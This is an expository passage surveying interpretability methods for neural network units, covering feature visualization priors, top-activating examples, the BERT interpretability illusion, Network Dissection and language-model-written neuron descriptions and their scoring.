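*DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt instead of a code. The prompt has to make Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, produce a picture that strongly activates the chosen units. This works best for units that detect things people have words for. A unit that detects a particular curve in a particular texture may have no prompt that describes it.

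### The prior as a probability distribution

All these methods fit a single formula, which the survey by Nguyen and colleagues sets out. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of encountering the image $x$, and let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the network assigns to category $y$ when it receives $x$. Their product is the joint probability of the image and the category:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x).$$

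The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so its gradient has one part for the network and another for the prior:

$$\frac{\partial \log p(x,y)}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x}.$$

A Langevin sampler draws random samples from a distribution by repeatedly climbing this gradient and adding noise. If we fix the category at the chosen unit $y_c$ and give each part its own step size, we get an update with three terms:

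$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial \log p(y = y_c \mid x_t)}{\partial x_t} + \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial \log p(x_t)}{\partial x_t} + N(0, \epsilon_3^2).$$

The $\epsilon_1$ term moves the search towards images that activate the chosen unit more than its neighbours. The $\epsilon_2$ term moves it towards realistic images of any kind, and $N(0, \epsilon_3^2)$ is random noise that keeps it from settling on one picture. Earlier methods correspond to particular settings of the three $\epsilon$ values.

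| Method | $\epsilon_1$ | $\epsilon_2$ | $\epsilon_3$ | What it assumes about images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularizer | 1 | 0 | 0 | All images are equally likely |
| Squared-pixel penalty | 1 | $\lambda$ | 0 | Pixels follow a bell curve around the average image |
| Blur, total variation, random shifts | above 0 | above 0 | 0 | Images are smooth, or keep their content when shifted |
| DGN-AM, applied to the code | 1 | 1 | 0 | Images come from the generator, with codes near zero |
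| Plug and Play Generative Networks, applied to the code | above 0 | above 0 | above 0 | A further network has learned which codes are realistic |

For the squared-pixel penalty, $\log p(x)$ is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x \rVert^2$ plus a constant, and its gradient is $-x$. The update therefore multiplies the image by $1 - \lambda$ at each step and then adds the network's gradient. Researchers usually subtract the average training image first, so the image fades towards that average instead of black.

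*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends this reading to any regularizer. Subtracting $\lambda R(x)$ amounts to assuming that images have probability proportional to $e^{-\lambda R(x)}$. In the two-pixel example, this makes the image $(1, 0)$ about 0.37 times as likely as a black one at $\lambda = 1$, and 0.14 times as likely at $\lambda = 2$. The picture changed from white to grey because we changed our assumption about how rare bright pixels are.

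A search without a regularizer, as in the first row of the table, also makes an assumption about images. It behaves as if every possible image were equally likely, and nearly all possible images are static. Nobody holds that belief about images, so leaving out the prior doesn't give us a neutral view of the unit.

The formula has limits as a justification. For a classifier's output units, $p(y \mid x)$ is a probability that the network computes. For a hidden unit, it is a softmax over the layer's activations, which isn't the probability of any category. Most methods also set $\epsilon_3$ to zero, so they climb to a peak instead of sampling. In high dimensions, a peak can be very different from a typical sample. For example, under a bell-curve prior on CaffeNet's 154,587 input numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable image is the average image, but almost every sample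 lies at a distance of about 393 from it, the square root of 154,587. Zhou and colleagues argue on such grounds that activation maximization can return extreme images that represent neither the unit's usual triggers nor natural images.

### Units with several facets

Searching for one image that strongly activates a unit causes a further problem when the unit responds to several kinds of image. CaffeNet's "grocery store" output, for example, has to respond to both rows of fruit and a shopfront seen from the car park. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues called these kinds facets and suggested that a search that doesn't specify a facet may combine fragments of several in one image.

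Multifaceted feature visualization uses the starting image to specify the facet. For an output unit, it records the activations in a late layer for each of the roughly 1,300 training photographs in the unit's category, then uses them to place similar photographs close together on a two-dimensional map. It divides the map into ten clusters, averages the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each, and starts a search from each blurry average.

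For "bell pepper", the pictures from the ten searches included a single red pepper on white, several yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. For "movie theater", they included rows of seats and the outside of the building at night. Some "grocery store" pictures showed so much fruit that the network's top prediction was custard apple or fig.

The starting image didn't always determine the result. Searches that began with stuffed peppers ended with whole ones. Perhaps the stuffing doesn't affect the unit, but whole peppers are also more common in the training data, and Nguyen and colleagues could not tell which was the reason. Hidden units were even harder to interpret. One responded to turtles, scuba divers, sharks, bells, human faces and trucks, yet every search, even from an average of faces or cars, produced something like a turtle in goggles. The unit may detect a goggle-like curve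 that all these images share, or it may be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated kinds of input. Further methods for locating the important pixels did not show which explanation was right.

Olah and colleagues got the differing images that led them to dog fur in a simpler way, without photographs, by rewarding differences between images optimized together. For each image $a$ they build a table $G_a$ of how strongly each pair of channels in a layer responds together, which is a rough description of its textures, and then add

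$$C = -\sum_{a}\sum_{b \neq a} \cos(G_a, G_b)$$

to the objective. The cosine is 1 when two tables have the same proportions, so the search gains by making the textures differ. For one unit in GoogLeNet, this revealed that it responds to several kinds of ball.

But the added term is another assumption, and Olah and colleagues found that it could make unrelated details, such as eyes, appear because they made the images differ. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues ask how different the images should be, and by what measure. Neither approach can determine how many facets a unit has. There were ten clusters for "bell pepper" because the researchers chose that number.

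### Fixing the frequencies: MACO

These recipes date mostly from the era of CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, and they work poorly on larger networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found part of the reason in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine stripes. Each pattern has a strength, called its magnitude, and a position, called its phase. When Fel and colleagues visualized a vision transformer's 1,000 output units with the older method, the pictures had far more energy in the fine patterns than photographs do.

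Their method, MACO, sets each magnitude $r$ to its average over the ImageNet photographs and lets the search change only the phases $\varphi$:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\bigl(r\,e^{i\varphi}\bigr),$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ adds the waves back together. They chose to free the phases because people recognize objects mainly by phase.

An image with two pixels has only two wave patterns, the sum $x_1 + x_2$ and the difference $x_1 - x_2$, and phase reduces to a plus or minus sign. Suppose that in photographs the sum averages 1 and the size of the difference averages 0.2. MACO then allows only the images $(0.6, 0.4)$ and $(0.4, 0.6)$. Our unit outputs 0.8 for the first and 0.2 for the second, so MACO returns $(0.6, 0.4)$. This correctly shows which pixel should be brighter, but the amount of contrast comes entirely from the photographs.

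Fel and colleagues compared 500 MACO visualizations per network with those of the older Fourier method. For the ResNetV2 classifier, six other networks identified the intended category in 82 to 97 percent of the MACO images and 20 to 64 percent of the Fourier images. The gain was smaller on Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far a set of images is from real photographs. MACO scored 231 against 250 for the FlexiViT transformer, and 313 against 318 for ResNetV2. People also predicted the networks' choices better after seeing MACO images.

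More realistic images produced lower activation. On FlexiViT, the full MACO method reached an average activation of 5.1. Without the random cropping and noise it applies during the search, activation rose to 11.7 and the FID worsened from 211 to 325. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may sometimes need a spectrum unlike that of natural images. *Feature Accentuation* (2024), which modifies a real photograph to excite a unit more, found MACO's results slightly noisier and lower in contrast than those of the Fourier method, and judged MACO "over-constrained" for that purpose.

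### Matching real images: VITAL

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) collects reference images and searches for a picture that produces a similar distribution of activations in the network's earlier layers, instead of maximizing the unit's activation. For an output unit, the references are random training images from its category. For a hidden unit, they are the image patches that activate it most.

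The method compares two distributions by sorting both lists of activations and averaging the squared differences between them. Suppose an ear-detecting channel has four positions, and a reference photograph with one ear gives 0, 0, 0 and 8. A picture with one ear anywhere matches perfectly. A picture covered with ears gives 8, 8, 8 and 8, for an average squared difference of 48. Ordinary activation maximization on the channel's mean would score the second picture higher, at 8 instead of 2, which produces the repeated fragments.

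A hidden unit's reference patches may share a background, such as the grass behind many birds. Görgün and colleagues therefore weight each activation by an attribution score that estimates how much it contributed to the target unit.

They tested the pictures for five networks using CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. For ResNet50, CLIP matched 66.6 percent of VITAL's pictures to the correct category, compared with 12.9 percent of MACO's and 69.1 percent of real photographs. For one large vision transformer, the figures were 68.2 percent for VITAL's pictures and 64.8 percent for real photographs. In a study with 58 participants, free descriptions of VITAL's pictures were also closer to the correct category than those of the other methods' pictures.

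These figures show that the pictures are readable, but the output unit plays little part in making them. In the basic version, the category label selects the references and the earlier layers supply the activations to match, so the unit's own activation is never used. CLIP should recognize a goldfish in a picture built to resemble photographs of goldfish, whatever the unit computes. Feeding the pictures back to ResNet50 gives better evidence, since it assigned 99.9 percent of them to the intended category. The unit does respond to these images, though this doesn't show which parts of them are necessary for the response.

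### Reweighting photographs: EnergyDPS

Zhou and colleagues replace the single best image with a distribution. They want a distribution $q$ that stays as close as possible to the distribution $p$ of natural images while its samples excite the unit to at least a level $m$ on average. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

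$$\min_q \int q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,dx \quad \text{subject to} \quad \int q(x)\,a(x)\,dx \ge m.$$

If we attach a multiplier $\beta$ to the condition on the activation and set the derivative with respect to $q(x)$ to zero, $\log(q(x)/p(x))$ must equal $\beta a(x)$ plus a constant. Hence

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta a(x)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that 90 percent of photographs give a unit an activation of 0, 9 percent give 2, and 1 percent give 4. With $\beta = 1$ the shares become 43, 31 and 26 percent, and the average activation rises from 0.22 to 1.66. The constraint is soft because weakly activating images remain, with less weight. A hard cutoff at 3 would keep only the last group, and moving the cutoff slightly could change which images count as evidence.

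EnergyDPS draws samples from $q$ using a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step, the model predicts the finished image, and EnergyDPS slightly changes the current noisy image in the direction that raises the unit's activation on that prediction.

Zhou and colleagues tested it on DINOv3, a vision model. Their units were not neurons but features from a transcoder, an auxiliary network that re-describes a layer with many features, few of them active at once. For 100 random features, they adjusted each method to reach a similar activation. On QualiCLIP, an automatic score of image quality, EnergyDPS averaged 0.58, MACO 0.42 and DiffExplainer, which searches through text prompts, 0.33. On another quality score, NRQM, the averages were 6.78, 4.49 and 6.75. (Their text describes the NRQM result as comparable to MACO's,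 but by their own figures it was DiffExplainer that came close.)

Raters who didn't know which method had made the images then scored each set of four from 1 to 4 for how clearly it conveyed a shared meaning. The four human raters gave EnergyDPS an average of 2.92, DiffExplainer 1.95 and MACO 1.92, and two AI models also ranked EnergyDPS highest. But the features have no known correct descriptions, so these scores measure how clear the theme of a set of images is, not whether the theme is correct.

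When the prior $p(x)$ is zero, $q(x)$ is zero for every $\beta$, however strongly $x$ excites the unit. Zhou and colleagues accept that their prior may miss "non-natural but model-relevant evidence".

### What the picture owes to the prior

These methods assume a good deal about images, though nothing about the unit, and the more they assume about images, the more readable the pictures become. When a visualization shows a whole pepper on a table, the table and the rest of the pepper may have come from the unit, the prior or both.

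Image priors have affected what researchers believed about networks. Some had concluded that classifiers learn a few telling details, such as colour or texture, and ignore the overall structure of objects, because networks confidently classified static and other unrecognizable images. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues concluded instead from their coherent pictures that networks also learn global structure and context. But their searches started from averages of real photographs, which already contained a rough layout. They noted that the resulting objects often did not follow the outlines in these averages and appeared at a different scale. This suggests that the network contributed some of the structure, but they did not consider it conclusive.

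Fel and colleagues and Görgün and colleagues both object to generators because nobody can separate the generator's contribution from the network's. Their own methods also use information from photographs. MACO, by Fel and colleagues, uses only the average strength of each wave pattern, which isn't enough to produce a beak, so a beak in a MACO image is probably due to the network. VITAL, by Görgün and colleagues, uses much more information because it matches its images to particular photographs.

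Defenders of priors argue, with good reason, that searching without them is worse. Olah and colleagues argue that unconstrained search produces adversarial examples, and that understanding how a network behaves in real life requires avoiding them. They place all the methods on a spectrum from unconstrained search to real photographs, so a researcher who looks only at photographs has chosen the strongest prior. Zhou and colleagues add that natural images are a sensible reference for a model trained on them, and that people can inspect them directly.

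Some evidence also suggests that a strong prior need not hide everything unusual. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the DGN-AM generator could draw only realistic pictures and were surprised to find that it could draw blurry and cut-up ones too. It also produced recognizable scenes for a network trained on a different dataset. So when the generator draws a coherent picture, it was at least capable of drawing a less coherent one.

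I think of these replies as establishing that a readable picture needs a prior, which is a claim about people.

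## Describing a unit from real examples and in words

A researcher can also run a collection of photographs through the network, record the unit's activation on each one, and look at those with the highest activations, called the unit's top-activating examples. Like feature visualization, this method assumes nothing about $f$, and it doesn't even need a gradient.

The main advantage of using real images is that each activation is the network's response to the kind of input it was built to handle. Real images also avoid the artefacts of synthesis, such as colours faded by a penalty or a table that a generator added under a pepper. The researcher still influences the result by choosing the collection, but anyone can look through the photographs and see what the collection contains.

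### Problems with the top of the list

Nguyen and colleagues object that a researcher has to test each unit on a large set of images. This objection is weak for an artificial network, because passing a photograph through the network once yields the activations of all its units. It is serious for a living neuron, because showing a million photographs at the rate Ponce and colleagues used with their monkeys would take between 56 and 83 hours.

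A bigger problem is that a collection may contain none of the images most informative about a unit. For example, Xiao and Kreiman's synthetic images excited the "goldfish" unit far more than any of their photographs did.

Real photographs also leave it unclear whether the bird or the branch caused the response. Work on vision transformers has found a way to narrow this down. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that people annotated about 6,600 features in three such networks. The features come from sparse autoencoders, which re-describe a layer in sparse features, much like the transcoder that Zhou and colleagues used. Describing a layer this way is itself a structural assumption. In the early layers, a feature often responded to only a few patches of an image, sometimes just one. If a network divides a 224×224-pixel image into 16×16-pixel patches,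 one patch is 1/196 of the picture, so the whole photograph gives almost no clue to what the feature responded to.

To fix this, the researchers showed annotators the patches with the highest activations as well as the whole images. Early features that had seemed uninterpretable then proved consistent. One of them responded to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lined up with the grid of patches. The researchers give no figure for how much the patches helped. Patches are less conclusive in later layers, where each position combines information from across the image, so a high activation at the bird's patch may still depend on the branch.

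Even a complete list of the photographs that excite a unit does not describe the unit. Nguyen and colleagues point out that such a list is usually long, and that it is not easy to work out what the photographs have in common. Researchers commonly look at the nine that excite the unit most, but these may represent only one of several kinds of image that it responds to.

### Ten photographs and two descriptions

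Suppose we run ten photographs through an invented unit and get the following activations. The last two columns show which photographs fit each of two possible descriptions.

| Photograph | Activation | "Dalmatians" | "Visible spots" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatian on a lawn | 0.96 | yes | yes |
| Dalmatian puppy asleep | 0.93 | yes | yes |
| Two Dalmatians running | 0.91 | yes | yes |
| Dominoes on a table | 0.68 | no | yes |
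| Polka-dot dress | 0.62 | no | yes |
| Ladybird on a leaf | 0.57 | no | yes |
| Dalmatian in a winter coat | 0.31 | yes | no |
| Labrador on a lawn | 0.12 | no | no |
| White teapot | 0.05 | no | no |
| Empty beach | 0.02 | no | no |

Someone who saw only the top three photographs would probably call this unit a Dalmatian detector. They would predict an activation above one half for Dalmatians and below one half for everything else. Those predictions are right for the top three photographs and the bottom three but wrong for the four in between, while predictions based on the description "visible spots" are right for all ten.

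Both descriptions fit the top three examples perfectly, so a viewer couldn't choose between them by studying those pictures more carefully. The dominoes and the dog in a coat do distinguish them, but neither would appear in a list of top examples. "Visible spots" is still incomplete, since it doesn't explain why the unit responds more to Dalmatians than to dominoes. A viewer would need a better description to predict the activation to within 0.1.

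### Units with several unrelated meanings

A polysemantic unit, such as the one in GoogLeNet that responds to cats, foxes and cars, is harder to describe because the inputs that activate it have no obvious common property. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) mentions a popular model in which such a unit is active whenever any one of several concepts is present. Under this model, a description that names only one of the concepts is too specific.

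Describing a unit from its top examples makes this mistake more likely. Suppose a collection contains 500 photographs of cats, with activations spread evenly from 0.8 to 1, and 500 of cars, with activations from 0.7 to 0.9. About 250 of the cats activate the unit more than any car does, so the top nine are all cats. If we remove the cats from the collection, the top nine are all cars, which supports a different description of the same unit.

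Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that this happens in practice. BERT, a language model from Google, represents a sentence by 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number in its final layer as a neuron. Among questions from the website Quora, those about the meaning of songs, such as one by Johnny Cash, activated neuron 221 most strongly. In passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences for the same neuron began with dates and described historical events. In a set of novels, the top sentences described somebody taking out an object, such as a document or a walkie-talkie.

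To find out how common this was, they used about 625,000 sentences from four datasets. Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained top examples or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons, compared with 14 percent of the random draws. But the patterns changed with the dataset, and averaged 2.5 per neuron across the four. Annotators found patterns just as often for random combinations of neurons, in 82 percent of sets, though nobody would expect these combinations to have a special meaning.

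Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest out in almost any direction are likely to be similar. The four datasets also occupy different regions, so each has a different group of similar sentences at its edge. Annotators contributed to the illusion too, since some found patterns much more readily than others. A clear theme among the top ten sentences is therefore weak evidence that the neuron detects that theme.

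Pooling datasets and taking the highest activations overall does not reliably show what a neuron does. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared pairs of datasets, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in 38 percent of cases, so unrelated sentences could activate a neuron about equally. In the other cases, the top ten from the pooled data would all come from one dataset, hiding what the neuron does on the other.

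*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) makes a more careful case for pooling. Its prompts came from the Pile, a collection of many smaller text datasets, and each set of top prompts drew on at least two of them. Consistent behaviour across such varied text is more convincing. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text.

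Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some meanings that held across datasets by using more than the top examples. They divided each dataset into five groups by activation and counted how often a given word appeared in each group. The count rose or fell steadily for between 23 and 30 percent of the pairs of neurons and words within a single dataset, but for only 1.9 percent in all four. That share is small but above chance, since randomly ordered groups would show a steady trend about 1.7 percent of the time in one dataset and almost never in all four.

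These results also affect how to read studies that ask people whether a unit looks interpretable. In the vision transformer study, the researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated features and raw neurons without knowing which was which, and found the features more interpretable in every layer. Such a rating measures how easily people find a theme, but doesn't test whether the theme predicts the activation on other images.

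### Matching units to labelled concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the viewer's judgement with a calculation. They assembled a dataset called Broden, with labels for objects, parts, materials, textures, colours and scenes. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, so the dataset records which pixels in a picture show a lamp, for example.

The method runs every image through the network and keeps the grid of activations that a convolutional channel returns, called its activation map. It sets a threshold that only the top 0.5 percent of the channel's activations exceed, counted over all positions in all images. It then enlarges each map to the size of the image and marks the region above the threshold. If $M$ is this region and $L$ is the region that carries a concept's label, the score is their intersection over union (IoU),

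$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|},$$

where the bars count pixels and the sums run over the images. If a channel marks 100 pixels, lamps cover 200, and 60 pixels belong to both, the IoU is 60/240, or 0.25. The channel's label is the concept with the highest score, provided that this exceeds 0.04.

An IoU threshold of 0.04 is low, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8 percent of their area. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they wanted to compare. This supports the ranking, but it doesn't justify calling a channel a lamp detector when it barely passes the threshold. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) reports that even in ResNet, which ranked as the most interpretable network, only a small fraction of units passed 0.04 for any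 concept. Only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit.

Bau and colleagues also asked people to check the labels. Raters saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, they accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 percent, because Broden had few suitable names for simple patterns. A unit whose concept is missing from the dataset gets a poor label or none. For example, the method returned "crosswalk" for a unit that a person described as responding to horizontal lines.

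Bau and colleagues tested whether single units are special by mixing AlexNet's 256 last-layer channels with a random rotation, which preserves all the information in the layer. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 percent. This seems to conflict with the finding that random directions in BERT look as meaningful as neurons, but both the networks and the tests are very different. Finding a theme in ten sentences is much easier than matching the outline of a concept across a labelled dataset.

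The calculation covers far more images than a person could look at, but it reduces each activation to whether it is above or below the threshold, so an activation in the middle of the range counts the same as zero.

### Descriptions written by a language model

By 2023, language models could write descriptions without a fixed list of concepts. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out the procedure in their course notes:

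1. Run 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and give GPT-4 the 20 that excite the neuron most, with the activation at each token (a word or part of a word). Ask it for a short description.
2. Give the description to a second instance of GPT-4, without the activations, and ask it to predict the neuron's activation at each token of some text.
3. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

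A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and 0 means the two have no linear relationship. This is the test of prediction on new inputs, with a language model instead of the human viewer.

OpenAI's announcement, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports descriptions for all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Atkinson and Feucht give an average score of 0.147 for the tenth layer. Scores were lower in deeper layers and fell sharply when Bills and colleagues applied the method to larger models. OpenAI suggests that some neurons may be highly polysemantic, or may represent concepts that people have no words for.

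The choice of texts used for scoring strongly affects the score. Most neurons are rarely active, so a small random sample may contain no text that activates the neuron. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores from top-and-random sampling, which mixes the neuron's top examples with random texts.

We can see what this can hide by calculating the correlation for both descriptions on the ten photographs, treating each "yes" as a prediction of 1 and each "no" as 0.

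| Photographs used for scoring | "Dalmatians" | "Visible spots" |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Top three and bottom three | 0.997 | 0.997 |

The descriptions make the same predictions on the six extreme photographs, so they get the same nearly perfect score. Scoring over the full range distinguishes them because it includes inputs on which their predictions differ. An extreme example can't distinguish descriptions that all predict it will strongly excite the unit.

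### Checking the highest-scoring descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the descriptions of 300 neurons, chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. They read each description as a claim that the neuron is active on everything the description covers and on nothing else. To test the first half of the claim, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put them into sentences. To test the second half, they searched a large body of text for whatever activated the neuron and checked whether the description covered it.

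The neurons responded to 64 percent of the inputs their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered 50 percent of the inputs the neurons responded to. A neuron described as responding to days of the week was active for "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not for "Thursday" in another. Another, described as responding to four-digit years, was active for 1959 but not for 2003. The descriptions were still informative, since their true pairings with neurons averaged 0.56 on a combined measure, while random pairings scored zero.

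Within this group, a higher original score did not go with a better result, and the correlation was $-0.1$. All the scores lay between 0.8 and 1, which makes a correlation harder to detect, but Huang and colleagues also give a reason why the original score could miss errors. They say it used ten texts, five top examples and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The top examples contain "2000", so only a random text could reveal the mistake. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is

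$$1 - 0.999^5 \approx 0.005.$$

The faulty description would escape detection 99.5 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues avoid this by looking for "2001" deliberately.

Language models can also design such tests. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, a system in which a language model proposes a hypothesis about a unit, generates or edits images to test it, and revises the hypothesis based on the unit's activations. This helps separate the bird from the branch, because the system can request a picture of one without the other.

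Its evaluation also relies on generated images, comparing a unit's average activation on images that should excite it with its average on images that should not. This favours descriptions that are too narrow. Images of Dalmatians would excite our invented unit and images of teapots would not, so "Dalmatians" would score well unless the generated images included a domino. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same bias in evaluations based on generated inputs and advise against relying on them alone.

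### Tests of the scores themselves

By 2025, researchers were scoring descriptions in so many ways that their results were hard to compare. Oikarinen and colleagues expressed the evaluations of 19 earlier studies in a common form, which compares a list of activations with a list of labels marking whether the concept is present in each input. They then tested 18 ways of scoring the match.

They illustrate the problem with a unit that responds to pets and a set of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall, the share of inputs exciting the unit that also fit the description, is 1 for both "pet" and "animal". Precision, the share of inputs fitting the description that also excite the unit, is 1 for both "pet" and "dog". IoU is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal", so only the correct description gets a perfect score.

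Researchers measure recall when they show people a unit's top examples and ask whether a description fits them. Bau and colleagues' check with human raters was close to this, so it could not have exposed a label that was too general.

The tests by Oikarinen and colleagues generalize this example. They took units with a known or well-fitting concept and damaged the labels, either by randomly deleting half of the positive ones or by randomly adding false ones until the number of positive labels doubled. A sound score should fall in both cases. To pass, a score had to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90 percent of units. They repeated the tests on simulated units that matched their concepts perfectly.

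In a separate test, they paired units of known function with correct and incorrect descriptions and measured how consistently each score ranked the correct pairs higher, where 1 is perfect. They describe ten experimental setups in the text but give the number as eight in the results caption. The table below shows the results for six of the scores on real units.

| Score | Fell when half the labels went | Fell when labels doubled | Ranking of correct descriptions |
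|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
| Correlation, uniform sample | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |

Of the 18 scores, only correlation on a uniform sample, IoU, F1, cosine similarity and AUPRC clearly passed both tests. Correlation failed with top-and-random sampling because it behaves much like recall when top examples dominate the sample.

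Most of the failures occur because units are rarely active. Suppose a unit responds to 50 of 100,000 photographs, and a description covers those 50 and another 50 that don't activate the unit. The description's accuracy, the share of all photographs it gets right, is 99.95 percent, almost that of a perfect description, but its IoU is 0.5.

Oikarinen and colleagues present these tests as a minimum requirement, and a score that passes them can still have other faults. Cosine similarity, for example, depends heavily on a unit's average activation. The ranking test needs units whose function is already known, such as the output units of a classifier. A unit in the middle of a network may not correspond to any concept on the evaluators' list.

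### From the sample to the unit

A good score on a random sample justifies a conclusion about untested inputs. Suppose a description correctly predicts whether a unit is active on 3,000 photographs drawn at random from a large collection. If the description were wrong on 0.1 percent of the collection, the chance of seeing no errors would be $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5 percent. We can therefore be fairly confident that its error rate is below 0.1 percent. This argument requires no assumption about $f$, but we have to settle on the description before drawing the photographs, so Oikarinen and colleagues say that researchers should use separate data for writing a description and for scoring it.

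A description can have a low error rate and still be useless. If a unit is active on one photograph in 10,000, the description "never active" is right 99.99 percent of the time. A researcher who wants to know what activates the unit needs a sample with enough active examples to measure the error rate on them separately.

The conclusion also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way. OpenAI warns that a high-scoring description could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it describes only a correlation. Atkinson and Feucht report a test of SASC, a method that describes any function from text to a number, whether the number comes from a neuron or a brain scan. On artificial functions with known descriptions, SASC recovered the right one 88 percent of the time. This fell to about 67 percent when the set of texts was restricted or when a lot of noise was added. They suspect that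 even these results are inflated, because the texts came from the same dataset as the known descriptions.

Suppose our spot-detecting unit also returns 0.9 for brick walls, but the collection contains no brick walls. The description "visible spots" still scores high, and a larger sample from the same collection won't change that. To rule out a response to bricks, we would need either a photograph of a brick wall or an assumption about $f$ that implies a unit which responds to spots cannot also respond to bricks.

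## Why the highest and lowest points do not determine the rest of a function

A feature visualization is one image with one activation, like a photograph from a dataset, except that no other image excites the unit more. Geirhos and colleagues proved that this gives no useful guarantee for predicting the unit's other activations if the viewer assumes nothing about the unit. Such a viewer learns only that the other activations can't be higher.

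### An idealized visualization

The theorems are about a viewer who gets more than researchers usually provide. The search always succeeds, so the image really is the maximum. The viewer also sees the image with the lowest activation and knows both activations exactly. These four items make up the visualization:

$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\; x_{\max},\; f_{\min},\; f_{\max}).$$

Some researchers now look at both ends of the range. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), which studies visual neurons in monkeys, starts from the 15 images that excite a neuron most and the 15 that excite it least. A language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, reads captions of these images and proposes which visual features distinguish the two groups.

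The viewer then uses some rule, called a decoder, to turn the visualization into predictions. For example, a person sees a picture of peppers and expects the unit to respond to peppers. Formally, a decoder $D$ takes the four items and returns a function $g = D(\Phi(f))$ that predicts an activation for every possible image. A decoder can be arbitrarily complex and use unlimited computing power, but its only input is $\Phi(f)$. It therefore makes the same predictions for any two units with the same visualization, and the whole argument depends on this fact.

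Geirhos and colleagues measure a decoder's error by its largest mistake on any image:

$$\lVert f - g \rVert_\infty = \max_x |f(x) - g(x)|.$$

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, calls this the worst-case error and contrasts it with the expected error, the average error over inputs drawn from some distribution. The expected error can never exceed the worst-case error, so a small worst-case error guarantees a small expected error. But a large worst-case error doesn't show that the predictions are bad on average.

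### Always guessing the midpoint

A viewer can guarantee a maximum prediction error without looking at the pictures. If a unit's lowest activation is 0.1 and its highest is 0.9, a viewer who predicts 0.5 for every image cannot be wrong by more than 0.4.

This is Proposition 1 in the paper. Every activation $f(x)$ lies between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$, so it differs from the midpoint $m = (f_{\min} + f_{\max})/2$ by at most half the range:

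$$|f(x) - m| \le \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}.$$

The midpoint rule uses only the two activations, not the two images. If the images help the viewer, some other decoder should be able to guarantee a smaller error.

### Two functions with the same visualization

No decoder can recover the rest of a function from its highest and lowest points, because different functions can share them. For example, a unit might take a single pixel with brightness $x$ as input, and the visualization might show a minimum of 0 at $x = 0.2$ and a maximum of 1 at $x = 0.8$. At least two functions fit this. The first, $f_1$, stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$ and then rises linearly to 1 at $x = 0.8$. The second, $f_2$, starts rising at $x = 0.2$ and has reached 1 by $x = 0.5$.

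| $x$ | $f_1(x)$ | $f_2(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

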